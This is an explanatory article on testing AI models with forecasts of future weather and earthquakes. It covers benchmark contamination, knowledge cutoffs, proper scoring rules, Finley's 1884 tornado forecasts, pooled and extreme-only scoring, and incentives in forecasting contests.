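# Forecasts of future natural events as tests of AI models

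## Why test models on events that have not happened yet

Researchers measure AI models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark works only if the model has not seen the questions before. But large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn from trillions of words of text, much of it from the public web, where most benchmarks also appear. A model that has read the answers can recall them instead of reasoning. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains test questions or their answers.

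Forecasts of future natural events avoid the problem of contamination. If a model is asked today for the probability of rain in Oslo next Thursday, its training data cannot contain the answer, because that day's weather has not happened yet. Meteorologists have graded forecasts like this since the nineteenth century. Seismologists do it too, and in the last few years researchers have begun asking language models similar questions. "Model" in this field can therefore mean either a specialised forecasting system, which turns measurements into predicted numbers, or a general language model, which also writes code and answers email. Contamination is mainly a concern for language models, but it can also affect a specialised weather model if its developers test it on storms that it learned from.

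### How test questions get into training data

The simplest way for test questions to enter training data is through a copied file. Benchmarks usually sit in public repositories, where programs that collect web pages for training can pick them up. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) list this route and three others: blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions; benchmark-like questions in the data used for fine-tuning, which is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset; and developers who deliberately add test items to raise their leaderboard scores. They searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For 13.8% of the questions, the top five results contained both a good part of the question's wording and the correct answer word for word.

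The presence of an answer on the web doesn't prove that a model memorised it. Reddy M and Karmakar therefore also reworded 100 questions to describe their subjects indirectly, and the average score of six models, all fairly old by now, fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. The drop suggests memorisation, but the evidence is weak because the sample is small and GPT-4o, which wrote the rewordings, may have made some questions harder. GPT-4o was also one of the six models tested, and its score did not fall.

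Developers who can search their own training data have better evidence of whether it contains benchmark questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open language models, reports that the models' developers removed 88,625 documents that overlapped with 18 benchmarks, and that most of the matches were near-exact copies. Even in the worst-affected part of the data, only 0.026% of documents overlapped. But because benchmarks are also small, a tiny share of the data can match a much larger share of their questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a similar check, in which about 0.09% of the data for the later stages of training matched 6.0% of all the benchmark questions, spread over 22 of the 30 benchmarks.

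*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting copies of test items from training data can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of the answers. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much remains in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data. They looked for training examples that share hardly any wording with a test item but would teach a model to solve it. They found at least one such example for 76% of the problems in the CodeForces test set and for every problem in MBPP, both programming benchmarks. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test set, verbatim, in one of Olmo's fine-tuning datasets, which the Olmo team has since corrected.

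The MBPP figure may overstate contamination, because MBPP's problems are beginners' exercises, such as flattening a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain solutions to them. The training experiments in the same work are stronger evidence. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both the seen and unseen halves. With duplicates mixed in at the rate found in real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, the gain on unseen items was still 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it to begin with. If the pattern holds more widely, contamination can raise a score even on questions that never leaked.

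### What a knowledge cutoff guarantees

One remedy is to ask only about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data should end. Researchers can then use events that have already happened and score the answers the same day. This kind of test, which uses past events and withholds later information as far as possible, is called a backtest.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared forecasting questions about events before the models' cutoffs, where the models had to act as if they did not know the outcome, with questions about events after the cutoffs. The mean squared error of the models' probabilities was 0.11 on the first set and 0.24 on the second, about what a forecaster gets by answering 50% every time. Human forecasters found the two sets almost equally hard (0.232 and 0.243). Each model got worse at its own cutoff, GPT-5.1 at September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2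 at January 2025, which rules out the explanation that the world became harder to predict. Telling a model to forget does not work, but most of its knowledge does seem to stop near the stated date.

A model's published cutoff date may not show which events were absent from its training data. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that these dates were not meant to separate training data from test data. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data runs through July 2025, but its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025. A test that used the January date as the cutoff would start six months too early. A stated date may also cover only the first and largest stage of training, and *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani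 and colleagues, 2025) warns that later stages can add newer facts. The standing instructions that a company attaches to its chatbot can also reveal events after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the instructions for Claude, which then had a cutoff of November 2024, mentioned the presidential inauguration of January 2025.

Documented cases of a model having much information about the world after its stated cutoff are rare, though. Paleka and colleagues got GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, to give the date of a summit in mid-November 2023, but they concede that it could have guessed the date from earlier news. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested many models on 1,713 questions about dated news events and looked for the points where accuracy dropped. Some models had two such points. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped in February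 2023 and again in December 2024, perhaps because its developers trained it in stages. In the cases they discuss in detail, the measured boundary fell before the declared date or close to it, so the results are evidence of blurred cutoffs rather than leaks. Asking a model for its cutoff is also unreliable, since Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early.

Someone who tests a model on past events cannot check whether it already knows the outcomes. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls the training cutoff "a selection criterion, not proof", and adds that a model's written reasoning can look clean even when the model knows the outcome. The cutoff also has to fall before the question opens, not just before it closes, because an event already under way leaves traces in the training data. *WorldReasoner* (2026) applies that rule to each pairing of model and question,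 and reports that without it, models with recent training data look better at forecasting than they are. The only firm limit on what a model could have learned is its release date, after which its weights normally stay fixed. But a test that starts on that day is nearly a test on future events.

### Ways to keep a test clean

Keeping test questions secret has two weaknesses. To test a closed model, examiners have to send the questions to the developer's servers, and outsiders cannot judge the quality of questions they never see.

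Benchmark developers can also keep writing new questions. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do this with recently released questions and programming problems. Each batch stays unseen for a few months, until the next generation of models trains on it. A new question may also be a reworded version of an old one.

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tests models without asking them questions. It collects newly published fiction, news, code and scientific papers, and measures how well a model predicts each next piece of text from the text before it. The latest round uses 7,000 samples from July 2026. The score is the size of the compressed text, because a better predictor could compress the text into fewer bits. This method needs few resources and no answer key. But new text repeats a good deal of old text, and Tan and colleagues note that a recent publication date is not enough to keep a test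 set free of material that models saw in training.

In a prospective test, every forecast is fixed before the outcome exists, so neither the training data nor a search engine can supply the answer. *ForecastBench*, a public competition between language models and people, follows this rule. Backtests, which use past events, have to block leaks through both routes. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call these parametric leakage (the outcome is in the model's memory) and feature leakage (it is in the material given to the model). The choice of questions introduces further leaks. Paleka and colleagues call the prospective test the gold standard but impractical for quick evaluation. A model may be out of use by the time the agreed data source settles a one-year question it answered.

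### Why natural events

The reasons for testing models on rain, storms and earthquakes rather than elections, share prices or film awards are largely practical. A rain gauge or a seismometer records the outcome, and whoever writes the question can name the station, the hours and the threshold in advance. By contrast, if the question is whether two countries will reach a ceasefire, people may argue for weeks about what counts. Readings from a thousand weather stations can also answer a thousand questions a day, although these are not a thousand independent trials, since one storm decides many of them together. Many stations have decades of records, from which the examiner can work out how often the event happens and so how well a forecaster could do without any knowledge of the day in question.

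An AI company can affect whether a product ships by June or whether a model passes some exam this year, but not whether it rains. Similarly, Gil (2026) writes in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* that in betting markets, it is much harder to trade on inside knowledge about weather than about drug trials or flight cancellations.

However, someone may have tampered with a thermometer. The betting site Polymarket reportedly settled its wagers on Paris temperatures using a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) reports that the sensor's reading jumped 4°C in twelve minutes on 6 April 2026, and that a user who had bet heavily on a warm day made almost €30,000. Another spike followed later that month, though press accounts disagree on the date. According to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering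 after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), one bet of $119 made a profit of $21,398, and no other station nearby recorded the rise. The French weather service complained to the police, people online speculated that someone had used a hair dryer, and Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport. There is less to gain from tampering with a test of AI models than with a betting market, but test designers can easily guard against it by settling each question with several stations or a dataset that somebody checks.

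In a prospective test, the model cannot have seen the answer, but it can still know the base rate, meaning how often an event of that kind happens over the long run. A language model has been trained on climate tables and travel guides, so it knows that Los Angeles is dry in July. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a case in which an automated checker flagged a text as a leak because it seemed to describe the weather of June 2025, after the model's cutoff. A second checker correctly recognised it as a general description of June weather in that place. Such knowledge is legitimate and a forecaster should use it, but it can earn a respectable score without any insight into the particular day.

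A language model with a search tool can also copy other people's forecasts. Weather services publish theirs several times a day, and Gil reports that The Weather Company is adding live probabilities from the betting market Kalshi to its app and website. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes forecasting as a benchmark that "prevents contamination", which is true only of the answers. The paper also notes that statistical forecasting does best where there is plenty of recurring data, and gives weather as its example. A language model that forecasts rain is therefore competing with specialised systems in the area where they are strongest.

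### One week of rain forecasts

Suppose that a town has rain on 30% of days at this time of year, according to its long records. Each evening a forecaster, human or machine, states the probability p of rain for the next day. The outcome o is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. An invented week might go like this:

| Day | Forecast p | Outcome o | (p − o)² | Same for a constant 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
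| Monday | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Tuesday | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Wednesday | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Thursday | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Friday | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Saturday | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Sunday | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Total | 2.8 | 3 | 0.76 | 1.83 |

The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean of the squared differences:

BS = mean of (p − o)²

Here it is 0.76 / 7, or about 0.109. Zero would be perfect, and 50% every day would give 0.25. By itself 0.109 says little, because a dry town is easier to forecast than a changeable one. It needs a baseline, a simple reference forecast that costs nothing to make. The standard choice in meteorology is climatology, which repeats the historical frequency for that place and season: 0.3 every day, in this town. Climatology scores 1.83 / 7, about 0.261. The skill score puts the two together:

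Skill score = 1 − BS / BS of the baseline = 1 − 0.109 / 0.261 ≈ 0.58

The forecaster's error was 58% lower than the baseline's. A skill score of zero would mean that the forecaster was no more accurate than climatology, the baseline drawn from the town's past records, and a negative score would mean that it was less accurate.

Seven days are far too few to trust this skill score. Saturday alone accounts for 0.49 of the 0.76. If Saturday had stayed dry, the same forecasts would have had a skill score of 0.75. Climatology also did worse than a constant 50% forecast this week, because it rained on three days rather than the two expected from the records. Over many weeks, climatology's score would settle at 0.21.

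The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by stating the probability that he or she actually believes. If the true chance of rain is q and the forecaster states p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when p equals q. With a true chance of 70%, the honest forecast costs 0.21 on average. Rounding it up to a confident 100% costs 0.30.

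A good score depends on two abilities, and a forecaster can have one without the other. The first is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance. This forecaster's probabilities add up to 2.8 rainy days and there were 3, which is encouraging, but a proper check needs dozens of days at each probability level. The second is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to rainy days than to dry ones. This forecaster discriminated well, with an average forecast of 0.67 for the rainy days and 0.20 for the dry ones. Climatology is well calibrated in the long run but has no discrimination, because it gives every day the same probability. A language model can also achieve calibration by repeating the base rate, so calibration alone is a poor sign of its ability.

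### From eclipses to earthquakes

How much a forecast can reveal about the forecaster depends on how predictable the event is. Astronomers can compute solar eclipses centuries ahead. The prediction that the Moon will cover the Sun over Luxor on 2 August 2027 has been in print for decades and is almost certainly in the training data of every large language model, so a model could answer correctly by recalling it. A test therefore needs future events whose outcomes are still uncertain given everything already published.

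The day of a large earthquake is at the other extreme, because no known method reliably predicts it. The best available forecast stays close to the base rate, except in the days and weeks after another strong shock, when the risk is clearly higher. If a fault breaks once in 150 years on average, the chance on any given day is about 1 in 55,000. A forecaster who gives that number every day will earn a nearly perfect Brier score of about 0.00002 without knowing anything about the particular day. The tornado forecasts that John Finley issued in 1884 are the classic example of high scores that come from rarity alone. A model with some real skill at forecasting the fault would score hardly any better, and the examiner might have to wait a century for an earthquake that revealed the difference.

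No honest forecaster can remove the error term q(1 − q) in the equation above, so good forecasters differ from bad ones only in (p − q)². For an eclipse, anyone with the tables can set p equal to q, and for the earthquake, the base rate gives a p very close to q. A test can rank forecasters only if q varies between occasions, moving well away from the base rate, and takes some work to estimate.

Daily weather is partly predictable for roughly two weeks. Small errors in measurements of the atmosphere grow from day to day, and after about two weeks a forecast for a particular day is hardly better than the historical average for that time of year. Averages over a whole week or season stay slightly predictable for longer, partly because the oceans change slowly. Examiners therefore have unusual control over the difficulty of a question, which they can set by choosing the lead time, the interval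 between the forecast and the event. For example, rain in a given town may be nearly certain or nearly ruled out an hour ahead, but a forecast made a month ahead is close to a 30% guess.

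## Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884: how to score well without skill

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. His forecasts covered 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day from March to May, he studied the latest weather map and labelled districts as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. A tornado forecast counted as correct if someone reported a funnel cloud inside the district during that time. According to Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, the results that Finley published in July set off a decade of debate about how to judge forecasts. His monthly figures add up to this table:

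| | Tornado reported | No tornado reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley judged himself by the share of all his forecasts that came true, which was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Within two months the geologist G. K. Gilbert found what he called a "serious fallacy" in this. Someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times out of 2,803, or 98.2%.

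Finley's forecasts did contain information. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts but only 0.9% of the others, so tornadoes were about 33 times as frequent when he forecast them. His true record may have been better, since he wrote that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some of the 72 false alarms could have been tornadoes that nobody reported. The percentage of correct forecasts is a poor measure of his skill because 2,680 of the 2,708 correct forecasts were of no tornado, which anyone could have predicted.

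### Correcting for luck

Gilbert's first proposal was to leave out the 2,680 easy successes. His "ratio of verification" is

hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) = 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) ≈ 0.228

This did not satisfy him, because common events earn a higher ratio than rare ones. The same calculation for Finley's "no tornado" forecasts gives 0.966. So Gilbert also subtracted the hits that a forecaster would get by luck. Finley forecast tornadoes on 100 occasions, and tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803. If he had picked his 100 occasions at random, he could have expected 100 × 51 / 2,803 ≈ 1.82 hits. Gilbert's "ratio of success" takes these away above and below the line:

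(28 − 1.82) / (28 + 72 + 23 − 1.82) ≈ 0.216

A perfect forecaster scores 1. Random forecasts score zero on average, and so does always forecasting "no tornado". When a critic named Curtis applied the formula to Finley's forecasts for June 1885, he got only 0.14.

In November 1884 the philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce offered a different answer in a short article in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. Peirce imagined that a fraction i of the forecasts came from an infallible forecaster and the rest from someone who said "tornado" at random, with some frequency r. Before a tornado, this mixture produces a warning with probability i + (1 − i)r. Before quiet weather, it produces one with probability (1 − i)r. The difference between the two is i, which the table supplies directly:

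i = hits / all tornadoes − false alarms / all quiet periods = 28/51 − 72/2,752 ≈ 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

By this measure, Finley's forecasts were as good as a mixture of 52% perfect knowledge and 48% guesswork.

Peirce's score is much higher than Gilbert's because it divides the false alarms by the very large number of quiet periods, so they lower the score only slightly. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes that for rare events Peirce's score is close to the hit rate alone. Suppose Finley had issued 400 warnings instead of 100, and caught 40 of the 51 tornadoes with 360 false alarms. His score would have risen to 0.65 by Peirce's formula and fallen to 0.08 by Gilbert's. Whether the extra warnings would have been an improvement depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed tornado, which neither score takes into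 account. Peirce did add a separate formula for the average profit from a forecast.

Meteorologists still use all three measures, mostly under names from later authors who reinvented them. Gilbert's first ratio is now called the threat score or critical success index, his second is called the equitable threat score, and Peirce's measure is often called the true skill statistic.

### Low probabilities and low errors

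Finley gave only yes-or-no forecasts. By 1890 a critic named Nichols was arguing that a small chance of a tornado could justify a warning when the same chance of ordinary bad weather would not. Nichols also argued that forecasts would be more useful if they showed their degree of certainty. A forecaster who states a probability can let the public decide what risk is worth acting on. But probability forecasts of rare events can also score well without skill.

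Tornadoes occurred on 51 of Finley's 2,803 occasions, or 1.8%. Suppose that a forecaster had stated 1.8% for every district and every period. The Brier score would have been

(51 × 0.982² + 2,752 × 0.018²) / 2,803 ≈ 0.018

That looks excellent, but the skill score is zero, because this forecaster did nothing but repeat climatology.

A test on rare events is therefore easy to game unless the examiner reports skill rather than raw accuracy. Besides climatology, CAWCR's *Forecast Verification* lists chance and persistence (the assumption that present conditions will continue) as baselines. A climatology baseline should come from earlier records. In 1889 the meteorologist H. H. Clayton criticised Gilbert's score because it used the frequency of tornadoes during the forecast period, which nobody could have known beforehand. The 1.8% figure has the same defect.

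### Proper scoring rules

Honesty is the best policy under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, and there is a general test for this property. Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p. If the penalty is S(p, 1) when the event happens and S(p, 0) when it does not, the forecaster expects a penalty of

E(p) = q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0)

The score is proper if, for every q, p = q minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other p does. For the Brier score, E(p) equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q), as in the week of rain forecasts. The first term is zero only at p = q, and the second does not depend on p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

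Other reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and the outcome, rather than the squared difference, the expected penalty is q + (1 − 2q)p. For any q below one half, this grows with p, so the best forecast is zero. A forecaster who believed the risk of a tornado was 28% would do best to state 0%, which is the same problem that Finley's percentages had.

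The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. The slope of the expected penalty is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The expected penalty is therefore again lowest at p = q, so this score is also strictly proper.

The two scores treat a confident error on a rare event very differently. Imagine three people who make the same forecast on all of Finley's 2,803 occasions:

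| Constant forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 0.0179 | 0.091 |
| 0.01% | 0.0182 | 0.168 |
| 0% | 0.0182 | infinite |

The second forecaster puts the risk about 180 times too low, yet has a Brier score only 2% worse than the first forecaster's, compared with 84% worse for the logarithmic score. The Brier penalty for a single event can never exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes 1.8% from 0.01% when a tornado occurs. The logarithmic penalty keeps growing as the stated probability shrinks, from 4.0 at 1.8% to 9.2 at 0.01%. If the difference between "unlikely" and "almost impossible" matters, as it does for earthquakes and floods, the logarithmic score is better, and tests of earthquake forecasts often use a version of it called information gain. But a single forecast of zero for an event that happens makes the score infinite, however good the forecaster's other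 answers. An examiner can prevent this by setting a minimum forecast, such as 0.01%.

There are infinitely many strictly proper scores, and they can rank the same forecasters differently. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of an event with a true probability of 70%. One forecaster states 90% and another 51%. The second scores better under the Brier score, but the first scores better under the spherical score, which is also proper. The choice of score also matters in training. In an experiment described in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), language models were trained on questions about past news events, with five strictly proper scores as alternative rewards. Honest probabilities were the best policy under all five, but the trained models forecast differently. Propriety determines only which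 forecast has the lowest expected penalty. Scores still differ in how steeply the penalty rises on either side, which affects a model that doesn't quite reach the minimum.

Many natural quantities, such as millimetres of rain, are not yes-or-no events. A forecaster can then give a whole probability distribution. Let F(z) be the stated probability that the outcome will be at most z, and let y be the actual outcome. The continuous ranked probability score is

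CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 otherwise. For each threshold z the integrand is an ordinary Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be at most z?", and the integral adds them all up. This makes the whole score proper. Suppose that a forecaster considers 0, 5 and 10 mm of rain equally likely, and 10 mm falls. Between 0 and 5 mm, F is 1/3, which contributes 5 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.56. Between 5 and 10 mm, F is 2/3, which contributes 5 × (2/3)² ≈ 2.22. The total is 2.8 mm. A forecaster who had simply said "5 mm" would have scored 5 mm, since for a single number the CRPS equals the size of the error. The ranked probability skill score, used in the AI Weather Quest competition, applies the same idea to a few broad categories instead of every threshold.

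### Splitting the Brier score

A single score does not show what a forecaster is doing wrong. Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's forecasts, worked out how to split the Brier score into three parts. To compute them, group the forecasts by stated probability. In group k the forecaster states p_k, and the event happens on a fraction o_k of the occasions. The overall frequency of the event is o. Within each group, the mean squared error is (p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k), by the same algebra that separated p from q for a single event. Averaged over all forecasts, o_k(1 − o_k) equals o(1 − o) minus the average of (o_k − o)². Therefore

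BS = average of (p_k − o_k)² − average of (o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term is the calibration error. The second, which meteorologists call resolution, measures discrimination. It is large when the event is much more common after some forecasts than after others, and it lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on how often the event happens and is greatest when it happens 50% of the time.

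Finley's table can serve as an example if we treat "tornado" as a forecast of 100% probability and "no tornado" as 0%. The second row of the next table uses the same forecasts but replaces those probabilities with the observed tornado frequencies, 28% after "tornado" and 0.9% after "no tornado."

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
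| Finley, as 100% and 0% | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.034 | −0.90 |
| Finley, as 28% and 0.9% | 0 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.14 |
| Constant 1.8% | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 |

Taken at face value, Finley's forecasts were far worse than climatology, but only because they were much too confident. With better probabilities attached, they had some skill, though this slightly overstates his skill because the probabilities come from the same three months as the forecasts. The skill score in the second row, 0.142 before rounding, exactly matches the one the mathematician M. H. Doolittle calculated for Finley in 1885 with his own formula. Murphy notes that Doolittle's formula is the square of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

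Separating calibration from discrimination is useful for judging AI models because faults in each need different repairs. A developer can often correct poor calibration afterwards by relabelling the probabilities, as in the second row, but no relabelling can create discrimination. A model that stated 51% before every rainy day and 49% before every dry one would be badly calibrated, but its forecasts would perfectly separate the rainy days from the dry ones. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a live competition for AI forecasting agents, derives a similar split for its own score.

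### Pooling different climates

Even a skill score can mislead if it pools results from places with different climates. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one town and 90% in another, and a forecaster gives each town its own percentage every day. The forecasts add no information about any particular day beyond the town's average, and their Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in both towns. If an examiner pools the results, the baseline is a constant forecast of 50%, the share of rainy days across both towns. That baseline has a Brier score of 0.25, so the skill score is 1 − 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.64. Measured against each town's own climate, the skill score is 1 − 0.09 / 0.09 = 0.

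Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrated this with an imaginary planet with two small islands and completely unpredictable weather. They drew random forecasts from each island's climate, and the pooled skill score rose as they made the two climates more different. They then scored real forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day in the United States, for January and February from 1979 to 2003. The equitable threat score, which is Gilbert's ratio of success, was about 0.415 when they put the whole country in one table. When they sorted the locations into six groups by how often such rain fell and averaged the groups' scores, it was about 0.28, so about a third of the apparent skill came from the pooling.

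Part of the problem is that places where the event is common dominate the combined score. In another of their simulations, the forecasts were worthless on one island (a score of about zero) and good on the other (0.53), where the event was about eleven times as common. The combined score was 0.50.

Finley's table pools 18 districts, so some of his skill may come from knowing which districts had more tornadoes. H. A. Hazen complained in 1887 that Gilbert's approach did not distinguish districts with many tornadoes from districts with few. A forecaster could earn a positive score without looking at a weather map, by issuing warnings only where tornadoes were common. Language models could do the same with their general knowledge of climates.

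The remedy is to compute skill separately for each place and season, then average the results. Another option is to ask about events that are equally common everywhere, such as whether the temperature will be in the top tenth for that place and date. Hamill and Juras also recommend a simple check before any comparison, which is to score climatology itself and confirm that it scores zero. Separate scores need more data, since a few weeks of forecasts leave only a handful for each town. Pooling raises a related problem when forecasters choose which questions to answer, so the competitions ForecastBench and FutureEval adjust scores for difficulty.

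### Scoring only the disasters

In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter in a trial over the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to show that if forecasts are judged only when disasters happen, the best strategy is to predict disaster all the time.

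They simulated 10,000 cases to show how strong the effect can be. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and random noise with twice the variance of the predictable part. One forecaster knew the predictable part and stated it. Another always stated the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes to it.

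| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| States the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| States the long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. Very high outcomes usually combine a high predictable part with a lot of luck. An honest forecast leaves out the luck, so it is too low in these cases. This happens even if nobody is trying to cheat. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that has sold out of strawberries by midday. If managers check the demand forecast only on such days, a well-calibrated forecast will look too low. The effect is weaker when the event is more predictable. In the simulation, the honest forecaster won even on the extreme cases once the noise was small enough.

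In a milder version of the mistake, the examiner counts all cases but gives extra weight to those where the event happened. This also makes a proper score improper. If a tornado counts w times as much as a quiet period, the forecaster who believes in a risk of q minimises the expected Brier penalty by stating

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With q = 1.8% and w = 10, the best answer is about 16%. As w grows, it approaches 100%.

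Lerch and colleagues found similar distortions in real economic forecasts. When they scored four models of US inflation only on quarters with high inflation, all four seemed worse at forecasting the current quarter than a year ahead. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) names two recent comparisons of AI and physics-based weather models that also scored forecasts only when an extreme event occurred. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) points out that one of the two also used a weighted score that covers all cases, though that score may favour AI models trained to minimise squared error.

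The remedy is to score every case, including all the alarms that came to nothing. An examiner who cares mainly about extremes can then put the weight on thresholds instead of outcomes:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

If w(z) is zero below 50 mm of rain, for example, the score is unaffected by how well the forecaster separates 5 mm from 10 mm. But it still penalises a forecast of 80 mm on a day that stays dry, because the weight does not depend on what happened. In the simulation, this score ranked the forecasters correctly, with 0.018 for the honest forecaster, 0.019 for the long-run average and 0.575 for the extremist. Evaluators can also safely select cases by the forecast rather than the outcome, for instance by checking what followed every warning.

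Lerch and colleagues found that threshold weighting was often no better than the ordinary scores at identifying the better of two forecasters. If no outcome in the test passes the threshold, the score favours whoever gave the extreme event the lower probability, even if that forecaster was wrong about the risk. Threshold weighting also needs a probability distribution, while many AI weather models produce a single number for each place. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) proposes a weighted score for comparing such models, and describes another approach that treats the forecasts for neighbouring grid points as equally likely forecasts for one point.

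### Prizes for first place

Under a proper score, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe. But many forecasters want to come first instead. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world politics, gave its top 2% the title "superforecaster", and AI developers compete for places on public leaderboards.

Witkowski and colleagues illustrate the difference with two forecasters who compete for a prize by predicting one event. The first believes that the event has a probability of 80% and knows that the second will say 90%. If the first forecaster also says 80%, they will have the better score only if the event does not happen, so they expect a 20% chance of winning. If they say 95% instead, they will win whenever the event happens, which raises that chance to 80%. The exaggeration worsens their expected Brier score but quadruples their expected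 chance of winning the prize.

People do act on such incentives. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data science platform Kaggle to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. He later explained that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize. Even if a language model does not try to win, its developers can choose which version to enter and how far to push its probabilities towards 0 or 100%. *Foresight Arena* describes its competition as incentive-compatible, meaning that participants do best by reporting the probabilities they believe, because its scores are proper. This is true for participants who want a good expected score, but not for those who care about their rank.

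*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that a longer contest need not solve the problem. Suppose that every event has a probability of either 10% or 90%. One forecaster knows which, and the others know nothing and say 50%. The informed forecaster's honest entry beats a constant 50% if the likelier outcome occurs in more than 70% of the events. If the same forecaster states 30% and 70% instead, more than 60% is enough. So the best forecaster gains by moving towards the others' forecasts, while weak forecasters gain by exaggerating. In this example the gain is tiny over 32 events, because the honest entry would already win more than 99% of the time. The paper also shows that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they can win and neither is sure what the other will forecast.

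Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Their remedy is a lottery in which better forecasts buy better odds. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 − (p − o)², so that higher is better. In the example above, the forecaster who believes in 80% and says so now expects to win with a probability of 50.5%. Saying 95% lowers it to 49.4%. Honesty pays again, but the winner of a single lottery is almost a matter of chance. For longer contests they propose one lottery per event, with the prize going to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win, though rain gauges under the same storm do not count as independent. The logarithmic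 score cannot be used here because its penalties have no upper limit, and the formula could produce negative chances.

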